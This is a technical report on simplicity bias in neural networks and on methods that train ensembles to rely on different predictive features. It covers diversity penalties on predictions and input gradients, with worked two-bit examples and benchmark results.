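# Training sets of neural networks to rely on different predictive features

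## The problem: one network, several equally good features

A neural network trained in the ordinary way tends to rely on the easiest property of the input that predicts the right answer. If that property stops being reliable once the network is in use, the network fails, even when the training data also contained a harder property that would have kept working. Some methods therefore train several networks on the same data and push them to base their answers on different properties, which makes it more likely that at least one will use the harder property.

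### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". A neural network computes this function through layers of arithmetic that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. For each input, it outputs a probability for every label. Training requires a measure of how wrong these probabilities are, usually cross-entropy, which assigns an example a loss of −log p when the network gave probability p to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The training loss L(θ) is the average loss over the training examples, where θ stands for all the weights.

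Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, so each step moves the weights the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The procedure doesn't use what the labels mean, so any weights that give the correct labels high probability are good enough.

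A feature is a property of the input that predicts the label, such as the shape of an animal or the colour of the ground under it. Developers normally test a trained network on held-out examples from the same source as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, for instance photographs of cows on beaches when every cow in training stood on grass. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not where the model will be used. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

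### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature even when a complex one predicts equally well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed an extreme case using images that join a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these images all reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the digits reduced their performance to chance, while randomising the photographs had no effect, even though a network that could use only the photographs reached 95.4%. Two common remedies did not help. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs deliberately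 altered to mislead it, left the networks dependent on the digit. Ordinary ensembles, which combine networks that differ only in their random starting point (the seed), failed in a test on synthetic numerical data. Ten networks were no more accurate than one, at 75%, because they all relied on the same simple, noisy feature and made the same mistakes.

The ensembles did work on data where every feature was equally simple. Networks with different seeds relied on different features, and combining ten of them added about 20 percentage points. So changing the seed apparently changes which feature a network relies on only if the features are similarly simple. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, confirmed the failure on images. They built collages of four blocks, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to predict the label, and trained 32 networks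 with different seeds. All 32 relied on the MNIST digit. On test images where only one of the other blocks still matched the label, even the best network scored between 50% and 51%, about chance.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) corrected the earlier verdict on adversarial training. It used the same digit-and-photograph images, but restricted the misleading alterations to the digit half and made them strong enough to erase the digit. The networks then scored 89% to 91% with randomised digits, compared with 49% to 52% when the alterations were weaker and could fall anywhere. This method requires knowing beforehand which half is the shortcut.

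The cross-entropy loss partly explains the bias. An example pushes on the network's output with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. At the start of training on two classes, p is about 0.5. Once the digit alone has brought p to 0.99, the push is fifty times weaker, and little gradient remains for learning the photograph. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on whether two bits differ (the XOR function) and a third bit almost always matches the label. They proved that SGD learns the third bit first, and that accuracy on the examples where this bit doesn't match the label tends to zero as the inputs grow longer.

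### Two features, one label

A small example, which later sections reuse, shows the problem. Each input is two bits, (c, s), where c is the complex feature and s is the simple one. In training, both bits always equal the label, a condition called complete correlation, so the training set contains only (0,0), with label 0, and (1,1), with label 1. A rule that fits this data must get those two inputs right but can assign either label to (0,1) and to (1,0), so four different rules fit.

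| Rule | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 1 if either bit is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rules make no errors on the training data or on held-out data from the same source. "Answer c" and "answer s" differ only on (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur in that data. The two mixed rules at the bottom also give opposite answers on those inputs, so two models can disagree on every unseen input even if neither relies on just one feature.

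More data of the same kind does not help choose between the rules "answer c" and "answer s". Each training example has probability 1 under both rules, so no number of examples changes the initial odds of one against the other. Teney and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of birds against blue skies. If bird and sky always occur together, the training set for the task "recognise birds" has the same images and labels as the one for "recognise skies". A procedure that returned the right rule for one task would therefore return the wrong rule for the other.

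In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They changed only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found that models with matching held-out scores behaved differently under tests designed to probe them. The 32 networks nevertheless all relied on the same digit, probably because a new seed can switch a network from one easy feature to another but does not lead it to a much harder one, as Shah and colleagues' ensembles suggest.

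Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when a larger dataset does change the feature a network uses. They model training as a search for the rule r that minimises

K(r) + N · D(r)

where K(r) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D(r) the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. It follows that the complex rule overtakes the simple one at

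N = [K(c) − K(s)] / [D(s) − D(c)]

Under complete correlation both rules predict perfectly, so the denominator is zero, no such N exists, and the simpler rule is favoured at every dataset size. On a benchmark of coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that real networks switched features along the path the theory predicts. An older result from Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained networks on 40,000 examples in which the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones 100%. The networks used only the simple feature, although the same amount of data was enough to learn the complex ones alone. Either the switch requires more than 40,000 examples, or the formula omits something about how gradient descent reaches a solution.

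Real datasets often contain a few exceptions, where the spurious feature and the true label disagree. The spurious ratio is the share of examples on which they agree, so 1 means complete correlation and 0.5 means none. At 0.95, one example in twenty is a (0,1) or a (1,0), and the data favour c. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, networks eventually learned the XOR rule once exceptions were common enough. Complete correlation is the hard case because the data contain no exceptions to learn from.

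### Finding several rules, then picking one

If the training set doesn't show which feature the network should use, that information has to come from elsewhere. Many methods for out-of-distribution data require it during training, for example as a label on every image identifying its environment. The methods in this report postpone at least part of that requirement. They work in two stages, which Lee and colleagues named "diversify" and "disambiguate".

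In the first stage, a set of models learns to fit the training labels while an added term pushes the models apart, either by penalising them for being sensitive to the same parts of the input or by making them disagree on unlabelled inputs. Ideally, one model learns "answer c" and another learns "answer s". The second stage picks one. Lee and colleagues give the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. If one model goes by the animal and another by the background, the correct label for a single picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. In the two-bit example, a label for (0,1) does the same. Larger sets need more labels because each yes-or-no label can at best halve the candidates, so choosing among 64 different error-free rules would take at least six. A person who knows the task can also choose without labels, by looking at which region of the image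 each model responds to and discarding the ones that respond to the background.

The two stages are not always cleanly separated. A method that trains models to disagree on unlabelled pictures of cows in the desert already uses outside information in the first stage, because it needs pictures that break the usual pairing. The first stage fails if no model in the set learns c, in which case no choice among them can help, while the second fails if a model has learned c but is not chosen.

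### Measures of success

Oracle selection means reporting the model in the set that scores best on the test labels. It directly checks the first stage by showing whether the set contains a model that uses the complex feature. It does not show which model a user could pick, because a user has no test labels. Teney and colleagues defend the measure as the performance that an ideal selection method would reach. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a study of how well image classifiers carry over to new visual styles, does not accept it as a valid way to compare methods, because it requires access to the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the gap between oracle and ordinary selection as possible leakage of test information, and recommends testing on several new domains at once to reduce it.

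Choosing the best of many models also inflates the score by chance. If 32 models differ only by random noise, the best will on average score about two standard deviations above the mean. A fair comparison is therefore between the best model in a diverse set and the best in an ordinary ensemble of the same size. This matters a lot on benchmarks where the gains are a point or two, but little on the collages, where the best of 32 ordinary networks was still at chance on three of the four blocks.

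Worst-group accuracy is a single model's lowest accuracy across groups of test inputs that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. The two-bit example has four such groups. If c is the true feature and s agrees with the label on 95% of the test inputs, the rule "answer s" scores 95% on average but 0% on its worst group. A high worst-group accuracy is good evidence that the model does not depend on the labelled spurious feature, but the measure would miss dependence on a third, unlabelled feature present in every group. A low worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret. When all four inputs are equally common, the rule "answer 1 only if both bits are 1" is right 75% of the time but still scores 0% on its worst group, so the measure does not distinguish partial use of c from none. The worst group also tends to be small, which makes the estimate noisy. With 50 examples, an accuracy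 near 50% has a standard error of seven percentage points.

Ceiling accuracy is the accuracy that the same architecture reaches when the complex feature is the only one that predicts the label. Teney and colleagues measured it for their collages by randomising all blocks but one during training. Their small network reached 99.7% on the MNIST block, 89.7% on house numbers (SVHN), 77.4% on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and only 68.7% on CIFAR-10. A score of 59% on the CIFAR-10 block is therefore about halfway between chance and that network's ceiling, though it is far below 100%. The ceiling depends on both the network and the dataset. The 95.4% in Shah and colleagues' experiment came from a much larger network on a different two-class CIFAR-10 task. Better tuning could also raise the ceiling, because it is measured from a training run. Even if a model reaches the ceiling, nobody may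 know to pick it.

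## Early diversity penalties on errors, predictions and gradients, 1995–2020

Researchers began to reward differences between networks in the 1990s, long before the work on simplicity bias. They averaged the outputs of several networks to improve accuracy, which works only if the networks make different mistakes. These early penalties compared predictions on the training set, where a network that uses the simple feature and one that uses the complex feature give the same answers. From 2017, some researchers compared input gradients instead, first to make models easier for experts to check and later to help ensembles handle unfamiliar data or withstand attacks. Comparing gradients can distinguish networks that use different features even when their predictions match, although none of these researchers set out to fix simplicity bias.

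### The ambiguity decomposition

The early theory concerns regression, where a model predicts a number rather than a class. Suppose several models give predictions f₁, f₂ and so on for an input whose true value is y, and the ensemble outputs their average, f̄. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

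The ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the ambiguity, Krogh and Vedelsby's name for the members' average squared deviation from their mean f̄. This follows from writing each member's error fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

If two models predict 8 and 14 when the true value is 10, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean prediction is 11, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. This equals the average error minus the spread, which is the mean squared distance of the predictions from their mean. Each prediction is 3 away from the mean, so the spread is 9, and 10 − 9 = 1. Two models that both predict 12 have a lower average error, 4, but no spread, so the ensemble's error is also 4.

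"We want the networks to disagree!" Krogh and Vedelsby wrote. To encourage this, they trained five small networks to imitate a square wave from 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each, but the ensemble did no better than when every network saw all the data. Ambiguity can be computed without knowing the true output, so they also used it to choose new training examples. They repeatedly searched 800 random inputs for the one on which the networks disagreed most and added it to the training set with its true value. The networks learned the wave with clearly lower error than when the new examples were random.

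### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao built a reward for spread into the training loss in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). All the networks train at the same time, and network i minimises

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − y)² + λ(fᵢ − f̄) · Σ(fⱼ − f̄), summed over the other networks j

The added term is λ times the product of network i's deviation from the mean output, fᵢ − f̄, and the sum of the other networks' deviations. Because all the deviations sum to zero, the term equals −λ(fᵢ − f̄)², so it falls as network i's output moves away from the mean. Liu and Yao hoped that the networks would specialise and that their errors would cancel.

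The gradient they used for network i's output is

(fᵢ − y) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, pointed out that the derivation treats f̄ as a constant in one step and as a variable in the next. The inconsistency is harmless because the result is still proportional to the gradient of the members' average error minus λ times their spread, a natural objective given the ambiguity decomposition.

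With λ = 0, the networks train independently, so in the example above the prediction of 8 moves up towards 10 and the prediction of 14 moves down. With λ = 1, the gradient reduces to f̄ − y, which is 1 for both networks, so both predictions move down and the 8 moves further from the truth. The ensemble then trains as one large network, because only the error of the average prediction affects the gradient. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* attributes the method's tendency to fit noise to this setting, in which the combined network minimises its training error without regularisation.

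The method improved accuracy in some settings. On a pharmaceutical dataset, Brown and colleagues reduced the squared test error of twelve small networks from 0.77 to 0.59. On Boston house prices, however, two older ensemble methods did better. The gains were largest with many very simple networks and shrank as the individual networks grew.

### Why spread on the training set cannot separate features

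The decomposition also limits these penalties. The ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the spread on any input is at most the members' average error on that input. Once every network fits the training data, both the average error and the spread on that data must be close to zero. Krogh and Vedelsby had already noted that networks trained to a low error on the same examples will hardly disagree on them.

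In the two-bit example, the training set contains only (0,0) and (1,1). If the labels 0 and 1 are treated as numbers, three pairs of models compare as follows.

| Pair of models | Average error in training | Spread in training | Spread on (0,1) and (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One answers c, the other answers s | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both answer s, but one adds 0.3 and the other subtracts 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

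Negative correlation learning assigns the same loss to the first two pairs at every value of λ. At λ = 1 the third pair also has this loss, because its error and its spread cancel. Using both features therefore does not lower a pair's loss, while a pair that uses only s can have any amount of spread. The penalty may still push the networks apart early in training, before they fit the labels, but it does not favour using c over a meaningless shift of the output.

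### What the reward does to large networks

The shifted pair in the table has a counterpart in real training. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, trained ensembles on the loss

(1 − β) · average loss of the members + β · loss of the ensemble

This equals the members' average loss minus β times the gap between that average and the ensemble's loss, and for squared error the gap is exactly the ambiguity. The networks train independently when β = 0 and jointly on the ensemble's own loss when β = 1. Jeffares and colleagues compared these two settings on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, using eight network designs and three to ten networks per ensemble. Joint training was less accurate every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points, although it optimizes the loss that matters at test time. For example, five ResNet-18 networks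 reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

Jeffares and colleagues call the cause learner collusion, in which the networks shift their outputs in opposite directions so that the spread grows while the average stays the same. They looked for it in four regression datasets. As β approached 1, the spread on test data often rose far above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each network's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, typically removed about half of the spread. Dropping a few networks at random also did much more damage near β = 1 than at lower values, as one would expect if the dropped networks had been cancelling the others' errors. The remaining half of the spread could be real diversity or shifts that vary from one input to the next, and the experiment does not show which.

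If the weight β on the diversity reward exceeds 1, the loss has no minimum, because moving the networks' predictions apart while keeping their average fixed can lower it without limit. For values below 1, most of the damage appeared only when β was close to 1, so a weaker reward may be safe.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four image collections. They either rewarded or penalised spread in the members' predictions, using four measures of spread and a range of strengths. The reward improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a moderate reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 71.1%, and a strong one lowered it to 70.2%. Penalising spread left 74% of the large-network ensembles at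 least as accurate as before.

Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large classifiers are already confident and right on most inputs. Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.99. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, they can differ much only if one becomes less confident. If it drops to 0.6, the average falls to about 0.8 and the ensemble's cross-entropy loss rises from 0.01 to 0.23. In regression, one network can guess too high and another too low, and the reward did help large regression ensembles in some of their tests. They also found that the extra disagreement was mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) had tried to avoid this harm by rewarding differences only in the probabilities of the wrong classes.

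These results concern the accuracy of the combined ensemble, which could fall on average even if one member had learned the complex feature. The arithmetic of the two-bit example is the stronger reason to doubt that these rewards would produce such a member. Abe and colleagues found the same outcome on a second set of photographs gathered separately from the training data, but they did not test data in which a spurious feature stops matching the label. They also did not test methods that compare gradients, so their findings do not apply to those.

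### From predictions to gradients

Two models can give the same output on a training input even though their outputs would change differently if the input changed slightly. If the two bits c and s can take any value between 0 and 1, the model f = c has the input gradient (1, 0) everywhere, and the model f = s has (0, 1). These gradients are perpendicular even at (0,0) and (1,1), where the models' outputs match, so a penalty on gradients can distinguish the two models using only training inputs.

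Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used input gradients to control which parts of the input a network relies on. They wanted experts to be able to catch models that are accurate for bad reasons, such as one that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given those patients better care. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, their loss for each example is

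cross-entropy + λ₁ · Σ A_d · (∂/∂x_d Σ log p_k)²

Here x_d is one component of the input, such as a pixel value, and p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. An expert sets A_d to 1 for components the network should ignore and to 0 for the rest.

When no expert is available, a procedure called "find-another-explanation" fills in A automatically. It trains one network without restrictions and marks the components where the network's gradient is large, for example at least two thirds of the largest one. It then trains a second network with a penalty on gradients at the marked components, and adds the components where that network's gradients are largest to the penalty for a third. The procedure stops when accuracy drops or the gradients no longer change, and an expert then reviews the resulting models.

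Ross and colleagues tested the procedure on images of five by five pixels in which two rules for telling the classes apart were completely correlated. In the first class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the second class, neither was true. Ordinary networks learned the corner rule from every random start. The second network in the sequence learned the top-row rule, and a third, barred from using either rule, did no better than guessing. The two rules used separate pixels, however, and a mask over pixels cannot separate features that occupy the same place in the image, such as an animal's shape and the texture of its coat.

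### Locally independent ensembles

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, replaced the sequence with a set of classifiers whose outputs should vary independently under small changes to the input. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, developed this into a training method for ensembles that have to work on data unlike the training set. They call two models f and g locally independent at an input x if a small step in the direction that raises g fastest leaves f unchanged. For a small step size ε, that step leads to x + ε∇g(x), and f changes by approximately

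f(x + ε∇g(x)) − f(x) ≈ ε ∇f(x) · ∇g(x)

The change is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. To stop the networks from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking their gradients, Ross and colleagues divide by the gradients' lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between them, and then square it. The full loss is

Σ (cross-entropy of each model) + λ · Σ (average of cos²(∇f, ∇g)), with the second sum over pairs of models

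The square matters because a cosine of −1 also means that both models respond to the same direction in the input, but with opposite signs. In the two-bit example, the penalty is 1 when both models answer s and 0 when one answers c and the other answers s. Both pairs fit the labels perfectly, so here the models can become different without losing accuracy.

Ross and colleagues compared their gradient penalty with negative correlation learning on two-dimensional data with large gaps, where many boundaries between the classes fit equally well. Networks trained with different random seeds learned almost the same boundary, as did networks trained with negative correlation learning at low values of λ. At λ = 2 or more, one of the two networks trained with negative correlation learning did no better than random guessing. A careful search between those values produced two accurate networks whose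 boundaries differed among the training points but hardly at all in the gaps. The gradient penalty produced clearly different boundaries in the gaps over a wide range of λ.

For each of five standard tabular datasets, they then trained on the half of the points closest to the centre and tested on points from the outer half. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the ensemble ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

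| Dataset | Different seeds only | Negative correlation learning | Locally independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF (heart scans) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The gain is substantial on two datasets and negligible on the other three. When Ross and colleagues split the data at random, the gain over different seeds was at most 0.03 on every dataset. They also chose λ and the number of networks using labelled points from the outer half. All the methods had this advantage, but someone without labels from the new conditions would have to set λ some other way.

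In their largest experiment, networks predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. With 1,000 training examples, local independence raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711, compared with 0.697 for negative correlation learning. With the full set of about a million visits, local independence made no difference, and the tuning procedure picked the weakest penalty available. Ross and colleagues suspect that more rules fit a small dataset, which would explain the pattern. Ordinary networks treated high blood creatinine as a mildly good sign, which puzzled the clinicians who looked at them. High creatinine and high urea nitrogen both point to kidney failure, but these networks relied on urea nitrogen. In the locally independent ensemble, one model linked high creatinine to a higher risk of death, as expected medically.

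This penalty can fail on images because most small changes to the pixels produce noise that no camera would record. Two networks can therefore have perpendicular gradients and still react identically to every realistic change. Ross and colleagues suggest measuring the angle only along directions in which real data vary, and show on a small artificial dataset that this restores the difference between the models. Teney and colleagues later faced the same problem when they used gradient penalties to counter simplicity bias.

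### The gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised similar gradients for the sake of security. An attacker who cannot inspect a network can train a substitute, find a small alteration that misleads it, and try the altered image on the real target. This often works because different networks tend to share weaknesses. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted an ensemble in which an alteration that raises one network's loss does not raise the others'. They added to the average cross-entropy a multiple of the gradient alignment loss,

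GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇Jₐ, ∇J_b)), summed over all pairs of networks a and b

where ∇J is the gradient of a network's loss with respect to the input. The formula is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine among the pairs.

The experiments used ensembles of five networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked them through substitutes with the same design and training data. For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy from 28.8% to 58.4% under a simple one-step attack and from 10.2% to 50.0% under a stronger multi-step attack. When the stronger attack could change each pixel three times as much, the penalty raised accuracy only from 6.3% to 11.7%. On unaltered images, it lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. *LOTOS* (2024), a later paper on robust ensembles, reports that work from 2021 achieved better protection by also limiting how quickly the gradients change from one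 input to the next, and therefore treats misaligned gradients as only part of the defence.

The gradient alignment loss is less suited to finding ignored features than the squared cosine. For two networks, the alignment loss is lowest when the cosine is −1, which they can reach by responding to the same pixels in opposite ways. Five networks cannot all oppose one another, and the lowest cosine that every pair can share is −0.25, which is much closer to perpendicular. Kariyappa and Qureshi measured only resistance to attack and accuracy on clean images, so their results do not show whether any of the five networks had learned a feature that an ordinary network would ignore.

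## Penalising aligned input gradients, 2021–2023

In 2021, Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 small classifiers at once to counter simplicity bias, penalising every pair whose input gradients pointed the same way. On the four-block collages, some of the resulting models used the blocks that ordinary networks ignore. On photographs, the best model gained only one or two percentage points, and selecting it required labels from the new conditions. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) came close to the highest achievable accuracy on every block with eight models, but they needed unlabelled images that break the usual pairing of the blocks.

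### How the penalty works

Each model consists of a feature extractor and a head. The extractor f, for example a ResNet already trained on photographs, turns an input x into a list of numbers h = f(x). A head is a small network that turns h into a score for each label. All the heads share one extractor, so 64 models need only one large network and 64 small ones.

Teney and colleagues measure how alike heads gᵢ and gⱼ are at h by

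δᵢⱼ(h) = ∇gᵢ*(h) · ∇gⱼ*(h)

Here gᵢ* is the highest score that head i gives to any label, and its gradient lists how that score would change with each number in h. The dot product multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds up the results. It is large when both heads respond strongly to the same numbers in the same direction. All the heads train together on the loss

Σ (cross-entropy of each head) + λ · Σ δᵢⱼ(h), with the second sum over all pairs of heads and all training examples

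A first-order Taylor expansion explains why this should produce different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. If a new input has features h′ close to the features h of a training example, then

gᵢ(h′) ≈ gᵢ(h) + (h′ − h) · ∇gᵢ*(h)

Cross-entropy makes the first term nearly the same for every head, because they all fit the same label. The penalty makes the gradients differ, so the predictions diverge as h′ moves away from h. However, the approximation holds only near the training data, and two heads will still agree on h′ if their gradients match along the step from h to h′.

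Comparing the heads' weights or internal activations would not work as well. Reordering the neurons in a network changes both without changing any prediction, so two heads could look different and still compute the same function.

The heads also have to train at the same time. Teney and colleagues first trained models one after another, much as Ross and colleagues had done with "find-another-explanation". On the collages, each new model relied on another pixel of the same digit and never on a different block, even after they had trained a very large number of models.

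In the experiments on photographs, the extractor stayed fixed while the heads trained, so no head could use a feature that h did not contain. Teney and colleagues point out in the follow-up that if the extractor were trained on the same penalty, it could copy one feature into several places in h. Each head could then read a different copy, and the gradients would be perpendicular even though every head used the same feature.

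### Two linear models

To see what the penalty favours in the two-bit example, let c and s take any value between 0 and 1, and let each model be linear, f = a·c + b·s. A model fits both training points, (0,0) and (1,1), whenever a + b = 1, so its gradient is (a, 1 − a) everywhere. The model "answer c" has a = 1, and "answer s" has a = 0. The table compares the dot product with the squared cosine that Ross and colleagues used.

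| Pair of models | Gradients | Dot product | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer s | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both average c and s | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | ½ | 1 |
| One answers c, the other answers s | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed weights | (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | −4 | 0.64 |

Simplicity bias would start both models near "answer s". If a = ½ + t for each model, the dot product is ½ + 2t₁t₂. As long as both models keep fitting the labels, gradient descent on the penalty changes t₁ in proportion to −t₂ and t₂ in proportion to −t₁, so their sum shrinks and their difference grows. Two identical models would both end up averaging the features, so the heads need different starting weights. Any initial difference then grows until one model favours c and the other favours s.

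The last row shows a side effect of leaving the dot product unsquared. The opposed pair also fits the training data, and its dot product is lower than the intended pair's. This dot product keeps falling as the opposed weights grow, so the penalty has no minimum in this example. After rounding, the outputs are still the intended ones, c from the first model and s from the second.

Teney and colleagues kept the plain dot product after trying many alternatives, which they list in a supplement. Neither cosine similarity nor a smooth maximum over pairs, like the one in Kariyappa and Qureshi's loss, did better. Taking the absolute value of each gradient component, which removes any reward for opposed gradients, gave similar results, so opposed gradients were probably not why the method worked. Squaring the components "did not work at all", and they do not explain why in the supplement.

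### The four-block collages

Each collage has four blocks, showing a handwritten 0 or 1, a house number 0 or 1, a pullover or a coat, and a car or a truck. Teney and colleagues trained on 51,200 grey collages, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, in which all four blocks matched the label. They used no extractor here, so each model processed the pixels directly with two layers of 16 neurons. Each of the four test sets contained 10,240 collages in which only one block matched the label.

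The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each set, chosen separately for each block. The last row gives the share of the ceiling accuracy that 96 models recovered, after subtracting the 50 points expected from guessing.

| | MNIST | House numbers (SVHN) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 penalised models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
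| 32 penalised models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 penalised models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Ceiling | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Share recovered by 96 models | 92% | 87% | 79% | 63% |

By comparison, dropout, which hides random pixels during training, never got above 55% on the three harder blocks, and three other standard regularisers stayed at chance.

The models also specialised. In the sets of 32, the model that did best on house numbers scored 79% on that block and at most 52% on any other. The best model on CIFAR-10 was less specialised, scoring 60% on that block and 56% on clothing. More models relied on the digits and the clothing than on the other two blocks.

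In later tests, small sets were less reliable than the table suggests. When Teney and colleagues reran the dot-product penalty for the follow-up, with smoother downsampling and a smaller network, the best of eight models reached only 53.5% on house numbers and 50.5% on CIFAR-10. With 128 models they got 84.9%, 71.6% and 61.5% on the three harder blocks, nearly the same as with the original 96 models. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which proposed a rival method, reports a test with only two models on data with two features, in which no pair captured either feature well. Tests in 2023 and 2024 examined whether larger sets help in general.

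### Smaller gains on photographs

Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) is a set of photographs of six activities, such as climbing and fishing. In the training photographs, each activity appears in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock. The test photographs show the same activities in other places, such as climbing on ice. Teney and colleagues trained sets of 64 heads on features from a fixed ResNet-50. They compared their penalty with two simpler ones that act on each head separately, one on the length of its gradient and one on the size of its outputs. The table gives test accuracy.

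| | Average model | Ensemble | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Penalty on output size | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Penalty on aligned gradients | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

The best model scored 2.2 points higher than the best model in an ordinary set, but only 0.1 points higher than the best models trained with the two simpler penalties, which is well within the variation between runs. BAR gives little evidence that training models to differ produces a better single model than regularising each one. It gives somewhat more evidence that doing so improves the ensemble, which beat the next-best method by 0.9 points, more than the variation between runs.

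The average model also improved, although training for variety might be expected to produce as many worse models as better ones. Teney and colleagues argue that this happened because ordinary training already finds the simplest rule, so any different rule is more complex, and on BAR the more complex rules happen to be better. They stress that this will not hold for every task.

They also argue that a diverse set of networks is more useful than a regulariser that suits one dataset, because a developer can't know in advance which regulariser will suit the next. A later experiment on the digit-and-photograph images supports this premise. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes two learned activation functions (an activation function is the simple function each neuron applies to its input). With no other change to the training, one made a network rely more on the first half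 of the image and the other made it rely more on the second half, though neither avoided shortcuts completely.

PACS is a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches that show the same seven kinds of object. A model is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. For this benchmark, Teney and colleagues placed the heads on a ResNet-18 that they had first fine-tuned on the three training styles.

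| Test style | Best of 64 ordinary heads | Best of 64 penalised heads |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| Cartoon | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Photo | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Sketch | 71.7 | 72.8 |
| Average | 82.9 | 84.2 |

The average of 84.2% beat the earlier methods in the comparison, which reached at most 82.4% with a network of the same size. Most of that lead came from careful tuning, because a randomly chosen ordinary head already averaged 82.0%. In a separate run on art paintings, the best penalised head scored 86.8%, compared with 86.1% for a penalty on the absolute size of the gradient.

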